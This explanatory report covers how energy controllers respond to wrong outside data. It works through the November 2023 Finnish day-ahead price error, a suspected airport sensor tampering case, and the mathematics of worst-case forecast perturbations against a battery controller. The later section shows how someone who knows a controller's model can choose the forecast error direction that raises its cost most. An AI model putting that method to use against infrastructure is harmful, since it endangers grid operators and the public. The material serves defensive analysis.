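# Why controllers' sensitivity to outside data matters for safety in energy and infrastructure

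## What the controllers are and which outside data they rely on

Software increasingly controls when machines in energy and water systems run and how hard they work. These controllers turn measurements and forecasts into commands for actuators, the equipment that does the physical work, such as battery inverters, pumps, valves and generators. Some of the data comes from the machine itself. The rest comes from outside and describes things the controller cannot change, such as tomorrow's electricity price, the temperature at six this evening, or how much power a city will use. These outside quantities are called exogenous inputs, and each arrives through a feed, often run by another organisation.

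A wrong number in a data feed can cost money, push equipment to a limit or make it work harder than it needs to, even when the software runs as designed. The harm depends on the controller's sensitivity, which is how much its actions, its cost or its distance from a limit change when an input changes by a given amount.

### A battery and its controller

*When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (Falezza, 2026) models a grid battery trading in Germany and Switzerland. The battery charges or discharges at up to 10 megawatts and stores 10 megawatt-hours, so it can go from full to empty in about an hour. Charging and discharging together lose roughly a tenth of the energy.

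The controller of such a battery measures the state of charge, which is how much energy the battery holds, and receives prices from outside. It sends a number to the inverter, the power electronics between the battery and the grid, to make the battery charge or discharge at a given rate or wait. It must stay within limits such as the maximum power and the lowest and highest permitted charge. If the owner has sold standby power to the grid operator, the battery must also keep some energy in reserve for that.

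*Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) makes the same distinction between internal state and outside data. The controller receives the battery's exact charge, but the outside data it receives may be wrong. It uses that data to choose a command, and the battery's next state depends on the command and the true values of the outside data.

### Three designs

The simplest arrangement passes a forecast to an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest or most profitable schedule within the constraints. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) studies this arrangement for a battery on the Indian day-ahead market. The operator forecasts 96 quarter-hour prices the day before and commits the battery to a schedule for the whole day, which can't be changed if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

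In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, takes in new measurements and forecasts, and plans again (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*). It can therefore discard a bad number within minutes, but if the feed stays wrong for six hours, every plan made during that time starts from wrong data.

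A neural network can also map inputs directly to actions, without producing a schedule first. Developers often train such a learned controller by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Unlike an optimiser, which treats a constraint as a condition its plan must meet, a network trained on penalties has only a learned tendency to stay within the limit, unless someone adds a separate check on its output. The network also produces no plan that an engineer could inspect to see which price led to which command.

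Real systems mix these designs. In Falezza's battery, a reinforcement-learning agent picks the bid in a weekly planner, an MPC layer runs daily, and an optimiser runs every 15 minutes. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes the boundary between MPC and some kinds of reinforcement learning as blurry, because both may learn a model of a building from data and then plan with it.

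### Who supplies the data, and how often

The controllers' main outside inputs are demand, temperature, sun, wind and prices. Falezza lists the public sources that a German or Swiss battery planner can use. AER (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's energy regulator, describes bidding software that typically works from five-minute market data. *AIFS forecast*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the timetable for the centre's AI weather model.

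| Exogenous input | Who supplies it | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand; wind and solar output | Grid operators; in Germany the network regulator publishes the figures | 15-minute steps | Falezza |
| Forecasts of temperature, wind and other weather | Forecasting centres and national weather services | Four runs a day, in six-hour steps up to 15 days ahead | ECMWF |
| Day-ahead electricity price | Power exchanges | One auction at noon for the following day | Falezza |
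| Short-term price and dispatch data | Market operator (Australia) | Every five minutes | AER |
| Gas and carbon prices | Commodity exchanges | Daily | Falezza |

A data feed can be out of date even when it is correct. The midnight run of the European weather model reaches customers at 05:45, and the next run reaches them at 11:45. Just before 11:45, a controller that relies only on this model is using a forecast that starts from conditions almost twelve hours old.

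### What is in real use

The best evidence of deployment comes from batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers most of the country's population. AER describes automatic bidding there as increasingly common. An opinion article, RenewEconomy's *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, goes further and has every large battery using some form of bidding platform. There is a lot of battery to bid: according to AEMO's *How Australia’s energy markets are evolving*, from the market's operator, grid-scale capacity more than doubled in a year to over 9 gigawatts by mid-2026. Energy-Storage.news' *‘One market into many’* reports that discharging batteries set the price in 46% of evening-peak intervals in the second quarter of 2026. (At that point the price is still an outside quantity for any one small battery, but hardly for all of them together.)

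Most of this automation is more conventional than the word AI suggests. Fluence (2026), a submission to the regulator by a company that sells bidding software, describes a machine-learned price forecast that feeds an optimiser. The optimiser has the market rules, the plant's limits and the trader's preferences built in. The software can send the market operator a new bid every five minutes, and human traders can override it. Fluence regards reinforcement learning as impractical for this job because it cannot reliably enforce physical limits. The company was arguing against new rules and so had good reason to stress human control, but the design it describes is ordinary.

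In buildings, these controllers are mostly still at the pilot stage. Khabbazi and colleagues found 104 papers with field tests of MPC or reinforcement learning for heating and cooling, about 4% of the 2,892 papers on the subject, and concluded that industry has not widely adopted either method. *From theory to practice*, a review of MPC in real buildings by Saloux, Candanedo and colleagues (2025), reports an average test length of 41 days. Mulayim and colleagues found only 43 days in total of earlier reinforcement-learning tests in homes. They then ran MPC and reinforcement learning for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both cut heat-pump energy by about a fifth, but the reinforcement-learning controller kept the house cooler and drew three complaints of discomfort.

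There is even less evidence for the grid itself. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys learned controllers that switch lines and reconfigure substations, a field that grew out of competitions on simulated grids. For industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, mostly gives examples of machine learning that spots faults, predicts maintenance or advises an operator. It also mentions local controllers that run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing, but its list mixes established and potential uses, so it isn't a count of deployments.

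### One wrong number, from feed to inverter

Fluence explains that batteries rebid often because forecasts change. When a forecast of demand or renewable output changes, so does the price forecast, which changes the battery's planned dispatch and its declared availability for the rest of the day.

In a hypothetical example for Falezza's battery, power costs €60 per megawatt-hour now and will actually cost €62 this evening. Since a tenth of the energy gets lost, the right decision is to do nothing. But in this example, an error in a temperature feed makes the evening look much colder than it will be.

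1. The demand forecast rises, because cold evenings mean electric heating.
2. The price forecast rises with it, to €120.
3. The optimiser finds a profitable trade: buy for an hour now, sell this evening.
4. The controller commands the inverter to charge at 10 megawatts, and the battery takes in 10 megawatt-hours for €600.
5. Evening comes and the price is €62. The battery sells the roughly 9 megawatt-hours it can give back for about €560.

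The owner has lost about €40, and the battery has gone through a full cycle with no benefit. Applying Falezza's wear allowance of €4 per megawatt-hour to the energy sold would add about €36 to the loss. The charge measurement was correct throughout, the optimiser found the best plan for its inputs, and the inverter carried out that plan correctly. MPC might have detected the error after ten minutes and stopped buying, but the energy bought in those ten minutes would already be in the battery.

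### Cost, limits and wear

Bad input can raise costs, push a system to or past a constraint, or increase actuator use. CISA's guidance uses "safety" only for physical safety, in systems that can hurt people or damage property, so it is sensible to ask whether each of these harms could do either.

Higher cost is normally only a financial problem, but it starts to matter for safety when it reflects the loss of energy that somebody needs. If a bad price forecast causes one battery to sell all its stored energy at five o'clock, the result is just a poor trade. If a large part of a region's batteries did the same before a shortage at seven, the grid operator would have to find the power elsewhere.

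Reaching a constraint is often harmless. Optimisers routinely run equipment at its limits because doing so is profitable, but this leaves no margin for the next surprise. Whether a wrong input can cause a limit to be broken depends on where the input enters. A price affects which plan looks best but not how the battery fills and empties, so a controller that measures its own charge correctly can stay within its charge limits even if the price is badly wrong. A wrong demand forecast can break a limit if the equipment has to serve that demand. If a water tank's controller plans for low demand and demand is high, the tank will run down, because the controller applied its constraint to the forecast level rather than the actual one.

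The consequences of breaking a limit also depend on what the limit protects. Fluence's optimiser includes the terms of the battery maker's warranty, and breaking those costs the owner money. Van der Sar and colleagues write that a grid operator must keep power lines within their heat limits, voltage within a safe range, and generation and load in balance. An overloaded line can overheat and sag dangerously close to the ground. If it disconnects, its power moves to other lines and may overload them.

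Standby power falls somewhere in between, because using the energy set aside for it creates a contractual problem for the owner and may also leave the grid without help when it is needed. Falezza's rule sets aside half an hour's energy for the fastest type of reserve and a full hour's for the next. A battery whose owner has sold 2 megawatts of the first and 3 of the second must therefore hold back 4 of its 10 megawatt-hours.

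Extra actuator use is easy to miss because each action is legitimate on its own. Noise in a price forecast makes some hours look cheaper than they are and others more expensive, and an optimiser chooses exactly those hours to trade. Mukherjee and Panda cite work by Matsumoto and Sasanuma showing that forecast noise leads batteries to trade too much for this reason. Mostly the extra use means replacing equipment earlier, which is a financial cost. It would become a safety matter if equipment with no spare, such as a pump that a town depends on, wore out and failed in service.

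### Accident, unfamiliar conditions, falsification

Li and colleagues distinguish natural noise, data unlike anything the forecasting model was trained on, and deliberate changes to the data. The harm can look the same to operators in the control room, but the causes require different tests.

Accidental errors come from faulty sensors, typing mistakes and ordinary forecast noise. The wrong electricity price in Finland in November 2023 was one example. Nobody designs these errors to exploit the controller's weak points, so a record of past errors gives some idea of what to expect.

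In unfamiliar conditions, the data may be accurate but the model out of date. Falezza's battery at first set its reserve bids from a rolling window of past prices. This worked badly when the market moved between crisis and normal times, because prices shifted faster than the window. After Falezza added a layer that recognises the type of market, the share of accepted bids rose from 34% to 58% in 2023. CISA's guidance lists this kind of drift as a separate risk from manipulation.

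Someone who falsifies data can choose the size and timing of the error. A small change at the right hour may do more damage than a large one at a random hour, so averages from past errors don't set an upper limit on the damage.

Someone can falsify an input without breaking into anything. In April 2026 French police began investigating a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris, whose readings settled bets on the prediction market Polymarket. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that the reading jumped 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April. Mealha dates a second odd reading to 19 April, while NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes one on 15 April that turned a $119 bet into a profit of $21,398. No other station in the area recorded the spike that NPR describes. The weather service filed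 a complaint, and the use of a hair dryer was only a rumour. Neither report connects the sensor with an energy system.

If somebody warms a thermometer, it correctly measures the warm air, and the reading reaches the controller over an intact network, on time, in the right format and from the right sender. Passwords and encryption protect the reading in transit, but they don't help if it was already misleading when it was sent. The controller can therefore be exposed even when the operator's own systems are in perfect order. Comparing the reading with those from neighbouring stations would show the problem, but only if someone had set up the comparison.

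### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

A data feed can have a small average error and still be unsafe. Mukherjee and Panda give a two-period example in which a more accurate forecast leads a battery to a worse decision. The battery can buy one unit of energy in the first period and sell it in the second, and trading costs 4 in total. True prices are 5 and 10. The forecast is 7 and 14, too high in both periods, but its gap of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. If the operator cuts the forecast of 14 to 10, the market's price cap, the mean squared error falls from 10 to 2. But the forecast gap is then 3, less than the trading cost, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing.

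A battery's profit depends more on how prices vary over the day than on their general level. If every price in a forecast is too high by the same amount *k*, the expected profit of a schedule changes by only −*k*(1 − η)*T*, where η is the share of energy left after charging and discharging and *T* is the energy charged. If Falezza's battery charges 10 megawatt-hours, an error of €10 per megawatt-hour in every price shifts the expected profit by less than €10 in total.

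Falezza's results support this. Trading on forecasts that put the hours in almost the right order of price earned 97 to 100% of what perfect foresight would have earned. Trading on a repeat of yesterday's prices, which can have a fairly low average error in calm markets, earned 33%. Falezza argues that any forecast with the right order leads to the same decisions, which seems too strong. In the two-period example, the order is right both before and after the cut, but the decision changes because trading has a cost and the size of the price gap therefore matters.

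The same trading cost of 4 also creates a threshold. A forecast gap of 4.1 sends the whole unit of energy through the inverter, and a gap of 3.9 sends none. A forecaster who is off by 0.2 on average would have an excellent record, but near the threshold an error of that size is enough to switch the command between the whole unit and nothing.

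## A wrong market price in Finland, November 2023

On 23 November 2023, the next day's electricity price in Finland fell far enough to trigger almost any controller set to buy when power is cheap. The trading company Kinect Energy had mistakenly offered to sell power it did not have, an average of 5,787 megawatts throughout 24 November. Finland was using about 11,000 megawatts at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023), so the offer was about half the country's consumption. The day's average price was −€203.40 per megawatt-hour, against a Nordic average of €35.28. From 14:00 to midnight the price was −€500, the lowest the auction allowed.

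Those hours are in Central European Time. The retailer Vaasan Sähkö's customer notice *Electricity market* (2023) puts the start of the lowest prices at 15:00 Finnish time, so they lasted until 01:00 on Saturday. The other fourteen hours must have averaged about €8 to give that daily figure. Traders had expected around €60, so the error distorted prices for the whole day, including the hours that looked almost normal.

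### How the auction sets a price

Buyers and sellers tell the exchange, here Nord Pool, how much they would trade in each hour of the next day and at what prices. The exchange accepts the cheapest offers first until they cover demand. The last offer accepted sets a single price for everyone in the area.

Suppose buyers want 100 megawatt-hours in some hour, whatever the price, and somebody adds a false offer of 50.

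| Seller | Offer (MWh) | Lowest price accepted | Sold normally | Sold with the false offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False offer | 50 | Any | – | 50 |
| Wind farm | 40 | €0 | 40 | 40 |
| Hydro plant | 40 | €20 | 40 | 10 |
| Gas plant | 40 | €60 | 20 | 0 |
| **Price for everyone** | | | **€60** | **€20** |

The next day the 50 megawatt-hours don't arrive, and the gas plant has no order to run. If the false offer exceeds everything that buyers want, the price falls to the minimum the exchange allows, and the exchange has to turn away sellers who would accept even that. This seems to have happened in Finland. Maarit Uusitalo, a manager at the grid operator Fingrid, said in Montel's podcast *Finland's Black Friday*, recorded the week after, that the false offer had displaced real generation and the auction had also cut back some genuine bids. Pontus de Mare of the Swedish grid operator told Bloomberg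 that "buyers bought something that doesn't exist".

### A wind forecast multiplied by a thousand

Kinect at first blamed an internal system error. In February 2024 MTV Uutiset reported the fuller account that the company had given the Finnish regulator. A human error had multiplied the production forecast for a wind farm by 1,000. The stand-in trading that day did not know about the error and submitted the bid. Kinect had meant to buy electricity for that Friday.

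The released copies of the account leave out how the multiplication happened, on grounds of business secrecy. Pekka Salomaa, a director of the Finnish energy industry's association, wondered whether somebody had mixed up kilowatts and megawatts, which would give exactly that factor. A true forecast of about 6 megawatts, the output of a small wind farm, would then have produced the whole error.

The Finnish price was therefore the second wrong number in a chain. The first was a wind forecast, an ordinary exogenous input, which made one company's bid wrong. The auction turned that bid into a price, which then became an exogenous input for every Finnish retailer, factory, battery and heating controller that followed it.

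The bid could have been stopped. Salomaa pointed out that Finland's wind turbines had together peaked at just under 6,000 megawatts that winter, so Kinect was offering about as much as the entire national fleet. Nord Pool's own system marked the bid with a red alarm, according to Montel's Norway editor, Gert Ove Mollestad, but staff did not act on it before the auction ran. Mollestad said that the exchange normally checks with a customer whose bid differs greatly from the day before. NVE-RME's *Request for information* (2023), a letter from the Norwegian energy regulator, confirms that such a comparison existed, since Nord Pool had described it to regulators in June of that year. The check found the error but could not hold up the auction.

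After the prices were published, Fingrid asked Nord Pool to rerun the auction. Nord Pool didn't, and confirmed that the price was final. Uusitalo conceded that the Nordic countries had no procedure for a second auction. The calculation covers most of Europe at once, so a new result for Finland could have changed prices elsewhere. This did not convince Riku Merikoski, an analyst at the energy company Axpo, because stock exchanges can cancel false trades. He thought even a five-hour delay would have been trivial compared with the damage.

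### Friday, 24 November

Fingrid published its first notice, *A market participant on the electricity exchange has made an incorrect bid* (2023), at 17:01 on Thursday, giving the size of the error and asking companies to trade actively in the later markets. Three hours later, in *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023), Fingrid warned that Friday's price did not reflect the true state of the electricity system. It asked producers to bring back the generation they had withdrawn and consumers to behave as they would on a normal Friday.

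Fingrid expected the same available capacity as on Thursday, and Uusitalo said that running out of power had not been the main concern. But Fingrid uses the auction result as its first plan for which plants will run the next day and how power will flow through the lines, and roughly half the supply in this plan did not exist.

The repair took place mostly in the intraday market, where companies adjust their positions after the day-ahead auction. Reuters (2023) reported that Fingrid also planned to buy there. When Argus published *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023), traders had exchanged 108.1 gigawatt-hours for Friday delivery, compared with 9.5 for Thursday. Kinect's false sale amounted to about 139 gigawatt-hours over the day, so the extra trade was roughly enough to replace most of it, and Kinect told the regulator that it had bought back nearly all. Hourly prices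 in this market averaged between €23 and €77, so anyone who compared the two markets could see that the day-ahead price was wrong by hundreds of euros.

There was no widespread blackout. On Friday afternoon, in *Electricity market disruption over, production and consumption in balance* (2023), Fingrid described control room operations as almost normal but said the bid had threatened the stability of the system. Its financial statements bulletin for 2023 (Fingrid, 2024) gives that year's transmission reliability as 99.99995%, the best on record. Merikoski knew of several reports of fuses blowing because people at the weak ends of distribution lines used so much power.

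Uusitalo recalled that demand jumped by about 1,000 megawatts at the change of hour when the −€500 price took effect, and peaked at around 13,000 megawatts. Consumption in the hours discussed was 1,000 to 1,400 megawatts higher than at the same time on Thursday, an increase of roughly a tenth. The podcast's host mentioned 17%, which Uusitalo did not confirm. Comparing two days is crude, but Fingrid had forecast about the same consumption for both, so most of the difference is plausibly a response to the price.

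MTV Uutiset described Friday's consumption as the year's record. That record was broken the following Monday, when consumption reached the annual peak of 13,210 megawatts, according to Fingrid's figures, so the Finnish grid could evidently carry Friday's load. Friday was risky because nobody had planned for that load and the generation plan was also wrong.

Fingrid's notices contain no frequency readings and no figure for what balancing cost that day. Frequency would be the most direct measure of strain because it falls below 50 hertz when consumption exceeds generation. Fingrid's report on the following winter, *Sähköjärjestelmän toiminta talvella 2023–2024* (2024), gives some sense of scale. During strikes on 1 February 2024, consumption fell more than 1,000 megawatts below forecast, and Fingrid had to call on 568 and 543 megawatts of downward balancing in two successive hours. This suggests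 that a forecast error of that size is manageable but uses a good deal of reserve.

*Form 8-K* (2024), filed by Kinect's parent company, World Kinect, puts the cost of the error at $48.8 million. Because the price was negative, Kinect had to pay buyers to take power it didn't have, then pay again to obtain that power. Merikoski could easily believe that the total for all companies was well above 100 million, but that was an informal guess a week after the event.

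### Ten thousand homes at the same hour

Suppose 10,000 homes each have a 5-kilowatt heater that must run for two hours a day. If households choose their hours independently, the heaters together draw about 4 megawatts on average, and the total varies little. If every home instead has a controller that picks the cheapest hours, the controllers all read the same prices and pick the same hours. The load then jumps from zero to 50 megawatts when the first of those hours begins, even though no controller has malfunctioned or communicated with another.

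It would take 200,000 such homes to add the 1,000 megawatts of demand that Uusitalo described. An increase of that size affects the grid much as the sudden loss of a large power station does, although people and machines may have spread the increase over several minutes.

A day-ahead price is fixed once the auction ends, so it can't rise and discourage buyers when demand surges, as prices do in many markets. It stayed at −€500 however many heaters came on, so the controllers couldn't detect from the price that enough of them had responded. Retailers normally anticipate their customers' reactions and include them in their bids, but they had no experience of such a price and had submitted their bids before anyone knew it.

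The controllers made money for their owners. A home on an exchange-price contract that used an extra 5 kilowatts for all ten hours consumed 50 kilowatt-hours and earned €25, before tax and network charges. A 10-megawatt battery would have earned €5,000 for one hour of charging. But a retailer had to pay the customer €500 for each extra megawatt-hour and also buy that energy at the later price. At an intraday price of €50, the retailer would lose €550 per megawatt-hour, or €27,500 an hour for the 10,000 homes. Merikoski said Finnish retailers lost considerable sums because their sales forecasts failed.

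It is unknown how much of the increase was automatic, because Fingrid's figures measure total consumption and do not separate heating controllers from people turning on saunas. Finns had known the price since Thursday afternoon and the media had covered it heavily, so people had plenty of time to plan their own electricity use. A jump right at the change of hour is consistent with both automatic control and people watching the clock. Fingrid's appeal may have held some people back, but a controller that reads only the price could not respond to it.

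A good deal of Finnish demand seems to move with prices. According to Fingrid's winter report, the difference between day and night consumption, traditionally about 2,000 megawatts, shrank to a few hundred on some days in the first week of January 2024. This is consistent with loads moving to cheaper night hours, although it again doesn't show how many did so automatically. Later that week, high prices and public messages brought consumption down.

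### A genuine price with the wrong meaning

The Finnish price, like the reading from a warmed thermometer, would have passed any check on its sender or transmission. Nord Pool calculated the price by its normal method, confirmed it and published it through its normal channels. The price was also only just within the permitted range.

Unlike the thermometer reading, the price was binding, and companies paid and received −€500. A controller that ignored the price as implausible would have cost its owner money, which makes this an awkward case for anyone designing a filter. The price was correct for the owner's bill but badly wrong as a sign of whether Finland had spare electricity. Price-following controllers use the price for both purposes, which usually works because power is normally cheap when there is plenty of it.

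Fingrid's appeal to consumers exposed the same problem. Finnish households had been told for a year and a half to respond to prices, and now they were being told not to. Merikoski asked whether people would have to call Fingrid next time to find out if the prices were real. A controller could in principle check, since Fingrid's warning was public about nineteen hours before the −€500 price began and the intraday price was available for comparison. But it would need an instruction for what to do when the sources conflict, and its owner would need a reason to give up the €25.

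The error was so large that everyone who saw the −€500 price knew something had gone wrong. Smaller bidding errors happen almost once a week, according to Montel's host, and Mollestad said they usually involve a hundred or a few hundred megawatt-hours for some hours of the day. An error of that size might move a price by a few euros, too little for anyone to issue a public warning but enough to change whether a battery near its trading threshold trades.

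Merikoski considered it pure luck that Kinect had sold too much rather than bought too much. A false purchase of the same size would have pushed the price up, producers would have prepared to supply demand that did not exist, and price-following controllers would have turned down heating in late November. Merikoski also worried that someone could do this on purpose, since such an obvious mistake had got through. Finnish media also raised the possibility of sabotage, until Fingrid made clear that the error was an accident.

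### What the regulators concluded

The Nordic regulators agreed to investigate Nord Pool together, with Norway's NVE-RME questioning the exchange. NVE-RME closed the case in October 2024. Its *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) found that Nord Pool had not broken any of its obligations under the EU rules for electricity auctions, even though the exchange's system had flagged a false bid for half of Finland's consumption and the exchange had let it set the price.

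A separate Finnish investigation under REMIT, the EU regulation on market integrity, was still open at that point. An honest mistake can still count as manipulation under REMIT, since Nord Pool's guidance on erroneous orders cites the EU's energy regulators' agency, ACER, as saying that manipulation does not require intent. This is because, as NVE-RME explains in its own guidance, all buyers and sellers in a price area get the same price, so one wrong order can affect all of them and give a misleading signal. NVE-RME judges each case separately. In a 2011 case, described in Nord Pool's *Statkraft Energi AS is given a violation charge*, the exchange charged the Norwegian power company 250,000 kroner for manipulation after a technical error, having found negligence but no intent.

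The recorded changes to safeguards are modest. Kinect told the Finnish regulator that it had introduced measures to stop wrong bids from reaching the market, but the details are not public. Nord Pool apologised and began investigating itself, according to EnergyWatch's *Nord Pool apologizes*. Finland took the matter to the EU's energy ministers in December 2023, and NVE-RME promised to bring the lessons into talks on revising the auction rules. Uusitalo had asked for a fixed step at which an exchange removes obvious errors before publishing prices, and Merikoski had raised the idea of limiting bids to what a company can physically deliver. In its closing letter, NVE-RME required neither measure but asked Nord Pool to continue strengthening its own efforts.

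SBC TV's *Αρνητικές τιμές ρεύματος* (2026) reports that one limit is moving the other way, with the minimum price in the day-ahead and intraday markets falling to −€600 under an ACER decision. If the same mistake drove prices to the new floor, a controller would earn a fifth more for each kilowatt-hour it consumed.

Rules for automated trading don't cover most of the controllers involved either. In a webinar on market surveillance, Fingrid (2025) gave the legal definition of algorithmic trading as wholesale energy trading in which an algorithm decides such things as whether to place an order, when, and at what price or quantity. This includes a bidding program for a battery but not a water heater that uses tomorrow's prices, because the heater places no orders. The definition doesn't apply even though 200,000 such heaters can affect the grid.

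### Other faults in auctions and prices

On 25 June 2024 part of Europe's joint day-ahead auction ran separately from the rest. Fingrid (2024) explained to market participants that if the calculation cannot finish on schedule, the organisers separate the exchange or price area that has the problem and run the auction for the others, announcing this by 13:05. Controllers may then receive the price late, and it is based on fewer bids than usual. Unlike in the Kinect case, the organisers have a prepared fallback, because this is a computing failure that they can detect when the calculation stops.

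On 15 September 2024, the calculation of Finland's imbalance price failed, as Fingrid announced in *Häiriö tasepoikkeaman hintalaskennassa* (2024). Companies pay or receive this price for the difference between what they planned and what they delivered or used. Fingrid said that it would correct the prices afterwards and that neither the exchange price nor the operation of the grid was affected. A battery whose controller had responded to the faulty price would have been settled at a different one, so its owner could lose money by following the published price, whereas the owner in the Kinect case of November 2023 gained by following it.

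More recent problems have also involved balancing, though the evidence points more to extreme prices than to broken data feeds. Rikke (2026), in *Hørte du om den måske største krise for VE i Norden?*, an article on a Danish consumer site, describes the imbalance price as central to a 2025 crisis and calls that crisis perhaps the largest ever for Nordic renewable energy. In Austria, the regulator alleges that a supplier exploited the grid operator APG. Groll (2026), in *Millionenbetrug an österreichischer Strombörse*, reports that two years earlier APG had too much electricity on the grid and too few companies offering to help, so it had to accept the price of the last one available, at an extra cost of about €5 million. If the allegation is right, the price correctly signalled that the grid needed less generation or more consumption, but its level reflected a lack of competitors. A controller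 could not have told from the price whether the cause was weak competition or a more serious physical emergency.

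## A grid battery that plans from a demand forecast

The Finnish bidding error was an accident, and the harm it did depended on where it fell and how other companies reacted. Li and colleagues studied what happens when someone who knows how a battery's controller works deliberately chooses the forecast error that does it the most harm. In their tests on real demand data, such an error raised the controller's cost by 8,500%.

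The mathematics behind that figure is sound, and it explains why two forecasts with the same average error can have very different consequences. But the figure depends on the controller making a five-day plan and never checking the battery's state again.

### The battery and its cost

The model describes the battery hour by hour with one equation:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + C·S(t)

The state x(t) is the battery's charge in hour t, measured as its distance from half-full. The action u(t) is how much the controller charges or discharges the battery, and S(t) is electricity demand, the exogenous input. A, B and C are fixed numbers that determine how strongly the current charge, the action and the demand affect the next hour's charge. For several batteries, they are matrices, or tables of numbers.

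The controller is designed to keep the battery near half-full, so that it can switch easily between favourable markets, and to limit wear. Its cost is the sum over all hours of Q·x(t)² plus R·u(t)². Q sets the penalty for straying from half-full, and R sets the penalty for charging and discharging, which represents wear. Because of the squares, doubling a deviation quadruples its penalty. The cost is a score, not a sum of money, so an increase of 8,500% doesn't mean an electricity bill 86 times as high.

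In the tests, A, C, Q and R are all 1 and B is −1. Taken literally, this means that demand fills the battery and the action empties it. The model comes from *Data Sharing and Compression for Cooperative Networked Control* (Cheng, Pavone and colleagues, 2021), which uses the more natural signs, so that charging raises the level and demand lowers it. Both versions give the same costs because squaring removes the sign. The examples below use the natural signs.

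### From a wrong forecast to a wrong plan

Let **S** be the list of true demands in each hour of the plan, **Ŝ** the forecast the controller receives, and **e** = **Ŝ** − **S** the error. For a five-day plan, each is a list of 120 numbers.

Every future charge is a sum of past actions and demands, so the total cost of a list of actions **u** has the shape of a bowl:

J = **u**ᵀK**u** + 2**k**ᵀ**u** + constant

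The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. The matrix K describes how steeply the bowl curves. The list **k** fixes where the bottom lies and depends on the starting charge and the demand. The best plan is at the bottom, **u*** = −K⁻¹**k**, where K⁻¹ undoes multiplication by K.

A forecast error moves the bottom that the controller sees. It changes **k** by L**e**, where the matrix L traces how demand in each hour affects the charge in later hours. The controller then chooses a plan **û** that differs from the best one by

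**û** − **u*** = −K⁻¹L**e**

So the error in the actions is linear in the forecast error: double one and the other doubles.

The cost behaves differently. The ground is flat at the bottom of a bowl, so a small step away costs almost nothing and only the curvature matters. The extra cost is therefore (**û** − **u***)ᵀK(**û** − **u***), and putting in the action error gives

extra cost = **e**ᵀΨ**e**, with Ψ = LᵀK⁻¹L

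The matrix Ψ has one row and one column for each hour. Each diagonal entry gives the cost of a one-unit error in a single hour, and each of the other entries describes how errors in two different hours interact. If that entry is positive, errors of the same sign in those hours have a higher combined cost than the sum of their separate costs, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

Cheng and colleagues derived Ψ for a benign purpose. They wanted to compress forecasts for a slow network, so they needed to know which parts a controller could do without. In their battery test, a forecast compressed to two numbers kept the cost within 5% of the best possible. Evidently, a few patterns in a demand forecast matter a great deal to the controller, and many others hardly matter.

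### The costliest direction

The size of a forecast error, δ, is the square root of the sum of the squared hourly errors. The error's direction is the pattern of which hours are wrong, in what proportion and with which sign. The perturbation bound limits the error's size but not its direction.

Multiplying an error by Ψ normally changes its pattern. For a few special patterns, called eigenvectors, Ψ only stretches or shrinks the error, by a factor called the eigenvalue. For a plan of T hours, Ψ has T eigenvectors **v**₁, **v**₂ and so on, all at right angles to one another. Their eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest.

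Any error is a mixture of these patterns, with amounts c₁, c₂ and so on. Because of the right angles, the patterns don't interfere:

- size squared: δ² = c₁² + c₂² + …
- extra cost: λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

The first pattern adds the most cost per unit of squared error, so an error of fixed squared size δ² raises the cost most when it lies entirely along that pattern. This worst error is δ**v**₁ or −δ**v**₁, and it adds λ₁δ² to the cost. Li and colleagues prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding a maximum under a constraint.

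Ψ does not include the true demand or the starting charge. Someone who wants to falsify the forecast therefore needs to know how the battery responds and what its controller penalises, but not how much electricity people will use. The operator too can work out the weak direction in advance, and could use Ψ as an alarm.

### Two hours worked by hand

Take a plan of two hours for a battery that starts half-full, and suppose that true demand is zero in both. The best plan is to do nothing, at a cost of zero. For this case

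Ψ = [1.4, 0.8; 0.8, 0.6]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Two forecasts, each wrong by one unit in each hour, lead to these plans:

| Forecast error, hours 1 and 2 | Planned charging | Actual charge above half-full | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.8, then 0.6 | 0.8, then 1.4 | 3.6 |
| +1, −1 | 0.4, then −0.2 | 0.4, then 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the first forecast, the controller charges the battery for demand that never comes, then does so again, adding to the surplus. With the second, it discharges some of the energy it stored. Both forecasts have a mean squared error of exactly 1, so they are equally accurate by the usual measure, but the first leads to nine times the cost of the second.

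The gap widens if the errors can differ in size between the hours. The eigenvalues of this Ψ are about 1.89 and 0.11, so the worst error pattern adds about 18 times as much cost as the mildest pattern of the same overall size. The worst pattern is (0.85, 0.53), where both errors have the same sign and the first hour has more weight because an early surplus stays in the battery longer. The mildest is (0.53, −0.85), where the errors have opposite signs.

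Errors of one sign are not always the dangerous ones, because which errors do harm depends on the controller's task as well as the data. Mukherjee and Panda show that a uniform error hardly matters for a battery that trades on prices. A forecast that is 5% too high all day could therefore be nearly harmless if it predicts prices but expensive if it predicts demand. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) exploits this by inverting the shape of a price forecast.

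### Five days of demand

For their main test, Li and colleagues took hourly consumption data from American Electric Power, a utility served by the eastern US grid operator PJM, and had the controller plan 120 hours. They also ran a test on 50 hours of data generated by a random process.

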